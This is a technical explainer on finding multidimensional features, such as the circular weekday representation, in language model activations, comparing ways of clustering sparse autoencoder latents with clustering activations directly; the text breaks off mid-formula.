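# Finding multidimensional features by clustering a language model's activations

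## Multidimensional features and two places to look for them

A language model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, try to find which parts of the activations carry which properties of the text. Much of this work is a search for single directions, such as one for French text or one for mentions of dogs. Some properties need more than one direction. The standard example is the day of the week, which several models represent as seven points in order around a circle, and a circle needs a plane. Researchers look for such planes, and for larger subspaces, in the activations themselves and among the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations into simpler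 parts.

### Activations and superposition

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one token and one layer. The activations that matter most here come from the residual stream of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its own output back. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. There is therefore little reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything, so researchers look for meaningful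 directions and subspaces.

A few thousand dimensions seem to hold far more than a few thousand properties. Chris Olah writes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that his team had resolved 13 million features in the company's model Claude, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude also had information about small coffee shops there and could answer questions about street intersections, which suggested to Olah that it had at least a hundred times as many features.

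The usual explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in small networks that when each feature is absent from most inputs, a network can hold more features than it has dimensions, at the price of some interference between them. An activation $h$ is then a sum

$$h=\sum_i f_i\,w_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength on this input, which is zero for nearly every $i$. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Give feature A the direction +1 and feature B the direction −1. A reading of +1 then means A, −1 means B, and 0 means neither. The scheme fails only when A and B occur together and cancel. If each occurs independently with probability $p$, that happens on a share $p^2$ of inputs, or one in ten thousand when $p$ is 1 per cent.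 Three features fit into a plane in much the same way, at 120 degrees to one another, provided only one is active at a time.

The formula combines two claims that Olah separates in the Anthropic notes. The first is that features add up, and that a stronger feature is a longer vector in the same direction. The second is that each feature is a single number times a single direction. Olah thinks additivity matters much more, and that most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change. The formula needs only a small change to allow them. The number $f_i$ becomes a short vector and the direction $w_i$ becomes a matrix $V_i$ with a few columns, so that $h=\sum_i V_i f_i$.

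### What makes a feature multidimensional

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed that repaired formula and found the weekday circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by clustering what sparse autoencoders had learned. In idealised form, day number $\alpha$ sits at $(\cos 2\pi\alpha/7,\ \sin 2\pi\alpha/7)$, so every day is next to the one that follows it, including Sunday and Monday. This is impossible if the days are ordered along a line. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, also found a cycle of days in Llama-3.1-8B, along with curved shapes for age, temperature and colour.

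Any two directions span a plane, though, so a plane alone proves little. Engels and colleagues need a way to tell one two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features that happen to appear side by side. They define a feature as a function that gives a vector to each input in some subset, the inputs on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits that vector into parts $a$ and $b$ for which at least one of these holds:

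- $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$;
- the feature is a mixture: on some share of the active inputs $b$ sits at zero and only $a$ varies, and those inputs do not overlap with the rest.

A multidimensional feature is one that no rotation and shift can reduce to lower-dimensional features. Correlation between coordinates is not enough to make a feature multidimensional, because a rotation can sometimes remove it. For example, the two coordinates of a stretched Gaussian cloud can be strongly correlated, but they become independent when the axes are rotated to line up with the cloud's long and short sides.

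Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of independent features. A town's name activates both, but if its latitude gives no information about its longitude, they are two features that are active together, not one two-dimensional feature. This example is idealised, and models probably don't store places this way. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) compared several geometries for models' representations of cities and found that a sphere fits best. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) also found that star positions lie on a sphere, with no sign of a flat chart. A point on a sphere has three coordinates whose squares add up to a constant, so fixing one constrains the other two, and rotating the axes doesn't change this. By the definition above, a model that stores places on a sphere very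 likely has one three-dimensional feature rather than two independent ones.

Their example of a mixture is the breed of a dog. Suppose a model represents each of seven equally common breeds on its own axis. Six sevenths of the tokens that name a breed name one other than beagle, and these all have a value of exactly zero on the beagle axis. Breed is then really seven one-dimensional features, no two of which ever occur together.

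Weekdays differ from this case in their geometry, although a token still names only one day. The seven days lie on a circle, and a straight line meets a circle at most twice, so no line in the weekday plane contains more than two days, and no direction gives most days the same value. The two coordinates are also not independent at any rotation, because a point's horizontal position on the circle leaves at most two possible heights.

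But two sevenths is more than zero, so if every Monday fell on exactly one point, a strict reading of the definition would make even the circle a mixture. Engels and colleagues accept that real data will not meet the conditions exactly, and they use two numerical indices of how reducible a feature is. The circle is also less like a mixture if the model uses the stretches between the days. Olah suggests asking whether "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral 7B, with phrases that put "very early" or "very late" before the name of a day, and the activations moved along the circle towards the previous or next day.

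None of this shows that the model computes with the plane, because the definition concerns only where activations fall over some body of text. Engels and colleagues list this as one of the definition's limits.

Not everyone accepts that planes are the right unit. Olah thinks one can probably write any multidimensional feature as a collection of one-dimensional ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, build a theory on one-dimensional "atoms". They prove that if activations are sparse sums of atoms, and the atoms occur in rich enough combinations, then no other equally economical decomposition exists. The theorem requires that no small group of atom directions can nearly cancel. Seven weekday atoms lying in one plane would break that condition, because any three vectors in a plane have some weighted combination that sums to zero. For the theory to cover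 weekdays, each day needs its own direction that extends out of the plane. Real weekday activations may well have such directions. The circle and the seven atoms would then both exist, and the disagreement would be about which of them the model's later layers use.

Jake Mendel argues in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) that superposition doesn't determine where each feature's direction lies, since almost any nearly orthogonal arrangement would work. Superposition alone therefore doesn't explain why a model places the days of the week in order around a circle.

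### What a sparse autoencoder does with a circle

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the terms of the superposition sum from activations alone. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give its standard form, which amounts to

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=\sum_i z_i\,d_i+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder turns the activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of non-negative numbers, most of which the nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets to zero. The decoder then multiplies each learned direction $d_i$ by $z_i$ and adds the results to a constant offset, which gives the reconstruction $\hat h$. Each unit of the SAE, with its strength $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, is called a latent. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ while a penalty or a hard limit keeps the number of active latents small.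 In the SAEs that *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, hundreds of the $10^4$ to $10^5$ latents are active at a time. The reconstruction error $h-\hat h$ is called the SAE residual, which is different from the residual stream despite the similar name.

Each latent in an SAE is a candidate feature, but an SAE splits a circular feature across several latents. Two latents could span the weekday plane, but then most weekday tokens would need both of them active. With seven latents, one for each day, each token needs only one active, which gives a lower sparsity penalty. Engels and colleagues argue from this that an SAE will tend to learn many directions within the plane rather than just two. This is called tiling, since each latent covers a small part of the shape. Bhalla and colleagues find a less regular pattern in real SAEs, where some latents respond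 to a narrow stretch of the shape, others respond to much of it, and several are redundant. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom think it unclear whether the weekday latents reflect the model's own representation at all, because the sparsity penalty favours one latent per value even where the model combines a few shared parts.

### Clustering latents or clustering activations

Both ways of putting the pieces back together can use subspace clustering. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, assume that each data point lies in one of several low-dimensional subspaces. In one of their examples, photographs of each person's face under changing light lie near a separate subspace. The task is to find, from the points alone, the number of subspaces, the dimension and a basis of each, and which points belong to which subspace. Ordinary clustering instead looks for points gathered around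 a common centre. Monday and Thursday lie on nearly opposite sides of the weekday circle, so a method that groups points by distance would probably return seven groups, one for each day, and miss the plane they share.

One approach is to cluster the directions $d_i$ of the SAE's latents. The assumption fits these directions fairly well. If an SAE has learned a direction for Tuesday, that direction should lie in or near the weekday plane with little else mixed in, because SAEs are designed to separate features. The number of points is also modest, at most one per latent.

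The other route is to cluster activations, but these don't satisfy the assumption that each point lies in a single subspace. The activation at the word "Tuesday" contains a weekday part and parts for the sentence's grammar, topic, language and much else, so it lies in a sum of many subspaces. The assumption technically holds if every combination of active features gets its own subspace, but with 100 features active out of 100,000 there are more than $10^{340}$ combinations, and none of those subspaces is the weekday plane.

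Two preparatory steps are meant to fix this. Both treat an activation as $h=Vf+b$, where $Vf$ is the feature one hopes to find and $b$ is the background, meaning everything else. Conditioning keeps only activations from tokens or contexts where the feature is likely to be active and the background varies less. Subtraction then removes an estimate $\hat b$ of the remaining background. The result, $h-\hat b$, equals $Vf$ plus an error, and if the error is small, the points lie close to the subspace spanned by the columns of $V$. In one simpler version, *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* sorts activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by plain k-means, which assigns each activation to the nearest cluster centre.

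All this is more work than clustering a list of latents, but the result need not depend on how an SAE happened to divide the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much that division can vary by training 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but a distinct minority had a match in almost none. Together, these unstable latents still spanned a subspace that other runs reproduced. In synthetic data with known low-dimensional features, the SAEs also recovered the right subspace, although the individual latents did not line up with the true features. This is what one would expect if each SAE represents the same subspace using different directions.

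The GPT-2 result supports the argument less directly than the synthetic one. The unstable latents responded mostly to rare surface patterns, such as fragments of words, and had little effect on the model's predictions. Their shared subspace had an effective dimension around 60 per cent that of the whole activation space, far larger than a weekday plane. Peng and colleagues also report more stability than many would expect. About 70 per cent of the features in their SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so it is unclear how far the figure carries over to the residual stream. If it does carry over, trusting an SAE's division is less risky.

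Another reason is that a feature appearing once in many millions of tokens may never get its own latent, yet it can be common in a conditioned set gathered for the purpose.

Bhalla and colleagues see the same two options of isolating the shapes from the model's representations or analysing SAE latents after the fact. They call analysing latents unreliable, because many latents respond to a mixture of things, but still judge it the best option until new methods arrive. Clustering activations, in turn, depends on the choice of tokens and the estimate of the background. A researcher who conditions on the seven weekday names has already guessed the feature and can only learn its shape. Discovering a feature that nobody had in mind requires conditioning on a wider set of tokens, which lets more of the background back in.

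## Clustering the latents of a sparse autoencoder

The main attraction of clustering an SAE's latents is that the SAE has already done much to separate the features. Engels and colleagues used this to build a search that needs no prior guess about which features exist. They group latents by direction, reconstruct the activations from one group at a time, and look for circles and other shapes in the reconstructions. Clustering activations directly is worthwhile only if it finds features that this search misses, or finds the same ones more reliably.

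### From learned directions to a plot

The search begins with the latents' directions alone, before any text comes in. For each pair of latents, Engels and colleagues compute the cosine similarity

$$s_{ij}=\frac{d_i\cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In the simplest version of the clustering, an edge joins any two latents whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and every connected piece of the resulting graph is a cluster.

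Two latents can share a cluster without resembling each other, as long as a chain of similar latents connects them. The method relies on this to group the latents of a circular feature. Suppose an SAE has seven latents in the weekday plane, one pointing at each day. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, which gives a similarity of 0.62. Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart, with a similarity of −0.90. A threshold of 0.5 removes the direct edge between Monday and Thursday but keeps the chain through Tuesday and Wednesday, so all seven latents share a cluster. With only five latents evenly spaced round the circle, neighbours would be 72 degrees apart with a similarity of 0.31, and the same threshold would leave each latent in its own cluster. The method therefore works only if the SAE's latents cover the circle fairly densely.

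Engels and colleagues argue that different clusters will span nearly perpendicular spaces, since no latent in one cluster is similar to any latent in another. A threshold of 0.5 only weakly supports this, because latents in different clusters can be little more than 60 degrees apart.

Text comes in at the next step. Engels and colleagues run the SAE on a large sample of activations, set every latent outside the chosen cluster $C$ to zero, and decode what is left:

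$$r_C=\sum_{i\in C} z_i\,d_i .$$

The method skips any activation on which no latent in $C$ is active. For a weekday cluster, this keeps mostly tokens related to days and removes whatever the SAE assigned to grammar, topic and other features. One operation therefore handles both conditioning and subtraction, which a researcher who clusters raw activations has to do separately. However, $r_C$ contains only what the encoder assigned to the latents in $C$, so it misses any part of the feature that stayed in the SAE residual or went to a latent in another cluster.

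The reconstructions still have as many dimensions as the activations, so the last steps are to reduce their dimensions and plot them. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular axes along which a set of points varies most, in decreasing order. Engels and colleagues plot the reconstructions on pairs of the leading axes and colour each point by its token. In their clearest cases, the circle appears on the second and third axes. The first axis measures how strongly the cluster is active, which sets the radius of the circle, so the shape is closer to a cone. They can also rank the clusters automatically with their two indices of reducibility, which leaves fewer plots to inspect.

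PCA plots can miss interpretable directions. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* describes a direction that orders events, people and concepts by historical period but is not a principal component of the latents' directions. Someone looking only at plots of the leading components would have had no particular reason to notice it.

### Why so many latents share one plane

The argument for clustering depends on SAEs putting many latents into one plane, and a penalty on the number of active latents encourages this. Many SAEs instead penalise the sum of the latents' strengths (the $\ell_1$ penalty), and one can show with a short calculation that this penalty has the same effect.

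Take a circle of radius 1 and $n$ evenly spaced latents whose directions have length 1. To rebuild a point halfway between two neighbouring latents exactly, both must be active, and their strengths add up to

$$\frac{1}{\cos(\pi/n)} .$$

With four latents the sum is 1.41, with seven it is 1.11, and with twenty it is 1.01, so each extra latent in the plane lowers the penalty a little. The sum can't fall below 1, because unit vectors whose strengths total less than 1 cannot add up to a vector of length 1. The loss penalizes only active latents, so the inactive ones add nothing to it, but they are no longer available for other features. The SAEs that Engels and colleagues trained for Mistral 7B use a penalty that discourages splitting one point between two latents even more strongly.

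In a further check on artificial data, an SAE with two latents was trained on points from a single circle. It had to use both latents and its constant offset on every point, because two directions with non-negative strengths reach only a wedge of the plane. With ten latents, the directions spread out around the circle and only some were active on each point, but nothing singled out one set of ten directions as the right one.

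In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove more generally that an SAE whose latents form a correct basis for a feature's subspace can lower its $\ell_1$ objective by moving continuously away from that basis, towards many overlapping directions. They also show that if a feature has $d$ dimensions and at most $k<d$ latents may be active on it at once, the number of latents needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially in $(d-k)/k$. The number drops to $d$ once $k$ reaches $d$.

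That count is for a feature whose values fill a sphere in its subspace. Weekdays occupy about seven points, so seven latents are enough, and a curve needs far fewer than a filled sphere. But SAEs can spread a feature over many latents even when it isn't the worst case. Dalili and Mahdavi embedded a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions with some noise and tested five standard kinds of SAE, each with 256 latents. All five spread every shape over tens to hundreds of latents. They propose dictionaries built from blocks of directions instead. They also note, citing *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), that an SAE may learn far fewer distinct features than its number of latents suggests.

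Before turning to language models, Engels and colleagues tried the full search on two circles in ten dimensions. The circles lay in perpendicular planes, and each data point was equally likely to come from either circle. They trained an SAE with 64 latents. Each latent that stayed in use lined up almost exactly with one of the two planes. Clustering these latents into two groups separated the planes, and reconstructing the data from each group recovered the corresponding circle.

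This test is fairly easy because no point contains both circles. Every point lies in exactly one of two planes, so ordinary subspace clustering of the points themselves should have worked too. The researchers also told the clustering algorithm to look for two groups. In a language model, by contrast, an activation contains many features at once, and nobody knows how many there are.

### What the search found

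Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B with different clustering algorithms. For GPT-2 they used spectral clustering, which divides a graph into a chosen number of groups using the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from the similarities. This required too much computation for the 65,536 latents of the Mistral SAE, so for that model they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, deleted every link with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster.

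| Model and layer | Latents | Clusters | Clusters inspected | Clear multidimensional features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 7 | about 25,000 | 1,000 | about 500 | days, months, years of the twentieth century |
| Mistral 7B, layer 8 | 65,536 | about 2,700 | about 2,000 | days, months |

Clustering yielded three features from about 500 plots and two from about 2,000, all of them related to the calendar. The features are convincing. In Mistral, tokens for "weekend" fall between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" falls between December and January, so the planes represent more than the names of the days and months. Patching experiments, which replace part of an activation during a run, also showed that the model uses the weekday circle. But one cluster in a thousand is a very low yield for a method of finding out what a model represents.

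The choice of threshold doesn't seem to be the main problem. Engels and colleagues varied it for Mistral and measured how closely any resulting cluster matched the weekday cluster. At low thresholds all the latents merged into one cluster, and at high ones each latent formed its own. The weekday cluster still appeared across a reasonably wide range in between. Changing the number of nearest neighbours made little difference. They tested only weekdays, though, and a feature with more widely spaced latents would need a lower threshold, at which other features might already have merged.

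They say they don't know why they found so few multidimensional features, and offer four possible explanations. They may have failed to interpret some of the clusters that scored well on their indices. Most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions. The clustering may be too weak. Or there may be few such features.

The last of these explanations now looks the least likely. Bhalla and colleagues found their curved shapes in Llama-3.1-8B just by giving it prompts that varied one property at a time. Llama is a different and newer model, so this doesn't prove that the search missed the same shapes in Mistral, but such features don't appear to be rare when researchers look for them directly. The higher-dimensional explanation is also plausible, because a sphere projected onto two axes looks like a filled disc, which a person looking through hundreds of plots could easily miss.

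A different clustering algorithm doesn't obviously help. HDBSCAN groups points in dense regions and labels the rest as noise. On SAE directions from Gemma-2-2b, it labels more than 90 per cent of latents as noise at every layer, and on GPT-2 small it places about 35 per cent in clusters at the best layer. Its clusters are often easy to interpret. One in layer 5 of GPT-2 small has eight latents, for days of the week and the word "yesterday", and a PCA of their directions again gives the circle.

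Other work on these directions has either looked for much coarser structure or started from a known feature. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) divided the encoder's directions into two groups and found that about a quarter of the latents lay mostly in a subspace with a quarter of the dimensions. Those latents responded to a narrower range of tokens. *Calendar feature geometry* replicated the weekday result in GPT-2 SAEs of several sizes, but it first selected the latents that responded to day names. The replication is good evidence that the geometry is present across SAE sizes, but it doesn't show that clustering would have found it.

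### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues think that latents shouldn't be clustered by how similar their directions are. Their argument starts from the different ways an SAE can represent a curved feature.

In the tidiest case, which they call capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the feature's subspace, and the same group accounts for every input on which the feature is active. Write $x$ for the feature's part of an activation and $k$ for the dimension of its subspace. The SAE captures the feature to accuracy $\varepsilon$ if some group $S$ of at most $k$ latents satisfies

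$$\Bigl\lVert x-\sum_{i\in S} z_i(x)\,d_i\Bigr\rVert\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every value of } x .$$

When the SAE has more latents available, it can tile the feature instead. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the shape with little overlap, so moving from Monday to Tuesday switches one latent off and another on. In dilution, several latents cover each stretch, and neighbouring stretches share many of them. The group then has many more latents than the subspace requires, often ten times as many.

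They prove that capture follows under certain conditions if an idealised procedure chooses which latents to activate. One condition is that every pair of latents in the dictionary has an absolute cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$, which is one third for a plane. Seven latents evenly spaced around a weekday circle break this condition, because neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62. The theorem therefore describes a dictionary quite unlike the ones that training tends to produce.

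Bhalla and colleagues tested which case applies in practice by training SAEs of five standard designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each known feature, they added latents one at a time, choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The total variance explained levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the dimension of the feature's subspace. They conclude that these SAEs are in the dilution regime. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that respond to the last digit, and so activate every ten years, and others that represent the decade.

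Latents for one feature need not point the same way. In the case of years, a latent for "ends in 7" and a latent for "the 1940s" describe the same number, but there is no reason for their directions to be similar. Capture is a bigger problem for the method, because the most efficient pair of latents for a plane is perpendicular and so has a similarity of zero. Any positive threshold would put the two in separate clusters unless other latents linked them.

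This criticism is weaker when latents cover a curve densely enough that each one resembles its neighbours, because those similarities link them all into one cluster. This is presumably why Engels and colleagues recovered the calendar circles. The criticism applies most strongly when an SAE covers a feature with few latents, or when the feature has more dimensions, so the same number of latents must spread out further. For example, four latents pointing to the corners of a regular tetrahedron have pairwise similarities of −1/3.

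### Grouping latents by when they are active

If direction is a poor guide, latents can instead be grouped by the tokens on which they are active. Clarke and colleagues did this on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b before Bhalla and colleagues did. They scored each pair of latents by its Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They then removed weak links between latents until the largest connected group had at most 200 latents, and ran PCA on the activation strengths of the latents in each group.

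Most latents were not grouped with any others. One of the remaining groups, in Gemma, contains latents that respond to phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". When the "some of" and "all of" latents are active together, the phrase in the text tends to shift from "many of" to "almost all of" as the "some of" latent weakens and the "all of" latent strengthens. The points between these latents are therefore meaningful, as they are on the weekday circle.

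The groups became smaller and fewer as the SAEs grew from 768 latents to 49,152. Clarke and colleagues take this as reassurance that latents in large SAEs can mostly be treated independently. But the trend may also arise because a larger SAE can shatter a feature into narrower stretches, so that its latents are less often active together. A method based on joint activity would then miss the feature. Under perfect shattering, the Monday and Tuesday latents have a Jaccard similarity of zero, as do two unrelated latents.

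To tell these apart, a measure has to notice that two latents avoid each other more than chance would explain. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets made of many small parts that each point up or down. They reduce each latent to $s_i=+1$ if it is active on a token and $s_i=-1$ if it isn't, and fit the distribution

$$\log p(s)=\sum_i h_i s_i+\tfrac12\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j-\log Z .$$

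The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the factor of one half is there because the double sum counts each pair twice. The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to be active together, negative if they exclude each other, and zero if they are independent once the state of all the other latents is known. With the others held fixed, the log-odds that latent $i$ is active are

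$$\log\frac{p(s_i=+1)}{p(s_i=-1)}=2h_i+2\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}\,s_j ,$$

so switching latent $j$ on raises them by $4J_{ij}$. This is more informative than a plain correlation. If two latents coincide only because both are common in news reports, and a third latent marks news reports, the couplings to the third latent can absorb the connection.

An exact fit would require a sum over every possible on-off pattern, which is infeasible for thousands of latents. Bhalla and colleagues instead maximise the product of the conditional probabilities, which amounts to fitting linked logistic regressions, with a penalty that removes weak couplings. They then run a standard community-detection algorithm on the absolute values $|J_{ij}|$, so that it groups latents that strongly exclude each other as well as latents that are often active together. As a check, they run PCA on each community's latent strengths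 and look for a sharp drop in explained variance after the first few components, which indicates a low-dimensional feature.

The signs of the couplings within a community also indicate how the SAE has represented the feature. The couplings are mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering, and mixed under dilution.

Exclusion is hard to detect between rare latents. Two unrelated latents that are each active on one token in 1,000 should coincide about 100 times in 100 million tokens, so finding no coincidences is strong evidence of exclusion. If each is active on one token in 100,000, the expected number of coincidences is 0.01, so finding none is almost no evidence. The approach may therefore work well for colours and temperatures but badly for features that appear only in unusual text.

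### How the similarity measures compare

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the Ising approach on artificial data much harder than two separate circles. They placed 48 shapes of eight kinds, including spheres, tori and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions, and built each data point by adding four of them together. SAEs with 512 latents came closest to capturing the shapes when about four latents could be active at once, fewer than the roughly ten that four shapes of two or three dimensions each should need. The couplings separated the shapes cleanly when roughly 8 to 16 latents were active, but the groups broke into fragments when many more latents were active.

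On Llama they then compared five ways of scoring a pair of latents:

- the cosine similarity of their directions
- the probability that one is active given that the other is
- the correlation between their strengths
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often both are active with what chance would give
- the Ising coupling

A good measure should give high scores to pairs from the same feature and low scores to pairs from different ones. The Ising coupling and the conditional probability did this best. Cosine similarity and the correlation of strengths failed to separate the features.

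The comparison covers only three features (colours, days and temperature), with three latents each. That makes nine latents and 36 pairs, of which only nine are within a feature. The comparison may also be unfair to cosine similarity. Elsewhere in the paper, Bhalla and colleagues pick a feature's best latents one at a time, removing what each explains before choosing the next. If the three latents per feature were chosen this way, the choice will have favoured latents that point in different directions. Three latents from a circle are also often too few to form a chain. Engels and colleagues used all the weekday latents, and in two models cosine similarity did group them.

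Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, give another reason not to dismiss direction. They clustered about 16,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b twice, once by cosine similarity and once by whether latents were active within the same stretch of 256 tokens. The two clusterings agreed more than expected by chance, by 954 standard deviations on one test. In a separate test, a latent's direction predicted its co-activation group, with accuracy 74 standard deviations above chance.

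These figures measure how certain the link is, and with so many latents even a modest link would be certain. The groups are also huge. One covers code and mathematics, another short messages and dialogue, and a third mostly scientific papers. Li and colleagues report that pairs of latents with more similar directions tend to be active together more often, so some of the relationship holds at a finer scale. But none of this shows that the latents' directions can be used to identify a single plane.

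Their use of long stretches of text might partly fix shattering, because the Monday and Tuesday latents could easily both be active within the same 256 tokens, even though they may never be active on the same token. But a long window also associates the Monday latent with "meeting", "schedule" and everything else that appears in the same documents. Engels and colleagues suggest a more direct way to combine the two kinds of similarity, taking the larger of cosine and Jaccard similarity for each pair of latents.

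### What co-activation recovered in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues ran the whole Ising procedure on one of their Llama SAEs, which has 32,768 latents and an average of 64 active per token. It recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate communities of latents. It also found a feature they had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific writing.

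This is a more interesting find than another calendar circle, because few people would have thought to write prompts for it, but it is a single example. Bhalla and colleagues don't say how many communities the procedure returned or how many of them made sense, so we can't compare its yield with the two features found in 2,000 clusters from Mistral. They use days as one of the features for comparing the measures, but they don't report recovering a community for days.

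Their warning that analysing latents after training is unreliable also applies to this procedure, because the groups can only be as good as the SAE's tiling of the feature. Capture and shattering both leave clear communities in the couplings. Dilution doesn't, because positive and negative couplings mix within the same group, and they found dilution in every SAE design they trained.

A feature's overall shape seems to vary less between SAEs than the individual latents do. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs, the latents' directions matched poorly, but the SAEs gave very similar coordinates for inputs from a single known feature. A researcher who manages to find the right group of latents can therefore put some trust in the shape it gives.

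Bhalla and colleagues also compared several ways to plot that shape, using the three best latents for days and for colours. Engels and colleagues plot the reconstruction from the chosen latents. That reconstruction followed the original geometry less faithfully than a simpler method, which projects the original activations onto the subspace that the latents' directions span. Apparently some of the shape in the activations is lost when the encoder determines which latents are active. But a projection also includes any other feature that overlaps the subspace. The activations in these plots came from prompts such as "It's {time} on {day}", in which little else varied.

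## Choosing which activations to compare

A researcher who clusters activations directly has no SAE to separate the features first, so they have to separate them partly through their choice of data. Two weekday tokens from different documents differ in topic, grammar, position and much else, and these differences are usually much larger than the one between Monday and Tuesday. Even plain PCA can find the weekday circle in a well-chosen set of tokens or prompts, but someone has to choose that set.

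### Sums over many subspaces

For a data point $x_i$, the assumption behind subspace clustering can be written as

$$x_i=U_{\ell(i)}z_i+\epsilon_i .$$

Here $\ell(i)$ is the index of the subspace the point belongs to, the columns of $U_{\ell(i)}$ span that subspace, $z_i$ is the point's position within it and $\epsilon_i$ is noise. The aim is to recover the labels $\ell(i)$. Bhalla and colleagues point out that activations have no such labels. For example, the activation for "Tuesday" in a football report belongs equally to the weekday subspace and the football subspace.

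Many clustering methods work by rebuilding each point from a few others in the same subspace. If an activation represents football and grammar as well as Tuesday, the other points must together supply all three, so they need not share the weekday feature. This is one reason Bhalla and colleagues prefer to cluster latents, though it matters less if a researcher first prepares the data so that one feature stands out.

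Giving each combination of active features its own subspace is impractical even with far fewer features than a real model has. *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* (2008) notes that sums of $k$ subspaces out of $m$ form a union of $\binom{m}{k}$ subspaces. With 1,000 features and three active at a time, that gives

$$\binom{1000}{3}=166{,}167{,}000$$

possible active sets. If every feature is a plane, each combination spans six dimensions, and it takes at least seven points in one of them to show that they share it. That comes to more than a billion activations even if all the combinations are equally common. The result would be a list of combinations, with the weekday plane inside 498,501 of them and nowhere by itself. *Subspace Recovery from Structured Union of Subspaces* (2013) uses the same count, but both papers start from known subspaces and ask which of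 them are active in a signal. With a language model, nobody knows the subspaces to begin with.

### A weekday circle in 768 dimensions

A simple example can be used to estimate how much the choice of data can help. Suppose activations have 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small, and each weekday token's activation is $h=c+b$. The weekday part $c$ lies on a circle of radius 1, and the background $b$ doesn't depend on the day. The background has a total variance of 50, spread evenly over all directions, so the variance in each direction is $50/768\approx0.065$. A typical activation is then about $\sqrt{50}\approx7$ units from the plane of the circle, while the circle is only 2 units across.

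The expected squared distance between two activations is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h-h'\rVert^2=\lVert c-c'\rVert^2+2\times 50 .$$

The background contributes 100 on average and the circle at most 4. The background's contribution varies from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about 5 if it is Gaussian, so a random pair of Tuesdays is farther apart than a random Tuesday and Wednesday about 46 per cent of the time. A method that groups points by distance will barely separate the weekdays.

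PCA does much better on the same data because it compares variance one direction at a time. Seven points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 have a variance of 0.5 in each of the plane's two directions, nearly eight times the background's variance of 0.065 per direction. The background's total variance is large only because it is summed over 768 directions. So among weekday tokens, the first two principal components span the circle's plane.

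Over a whole corpus, this advantage disappears. If weekdays are one token in 1,000, the circle's variance falls to about 0.0005 per direction, less than a hundredth of the background's. PCA could still find it in principle if the background were perfectly even, given enough data. A standard result on random matrices says that the leading components start to line up with a feature once the number of activations exceeds roughly

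$$n\approx d\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{v}\right)^2 ,$$

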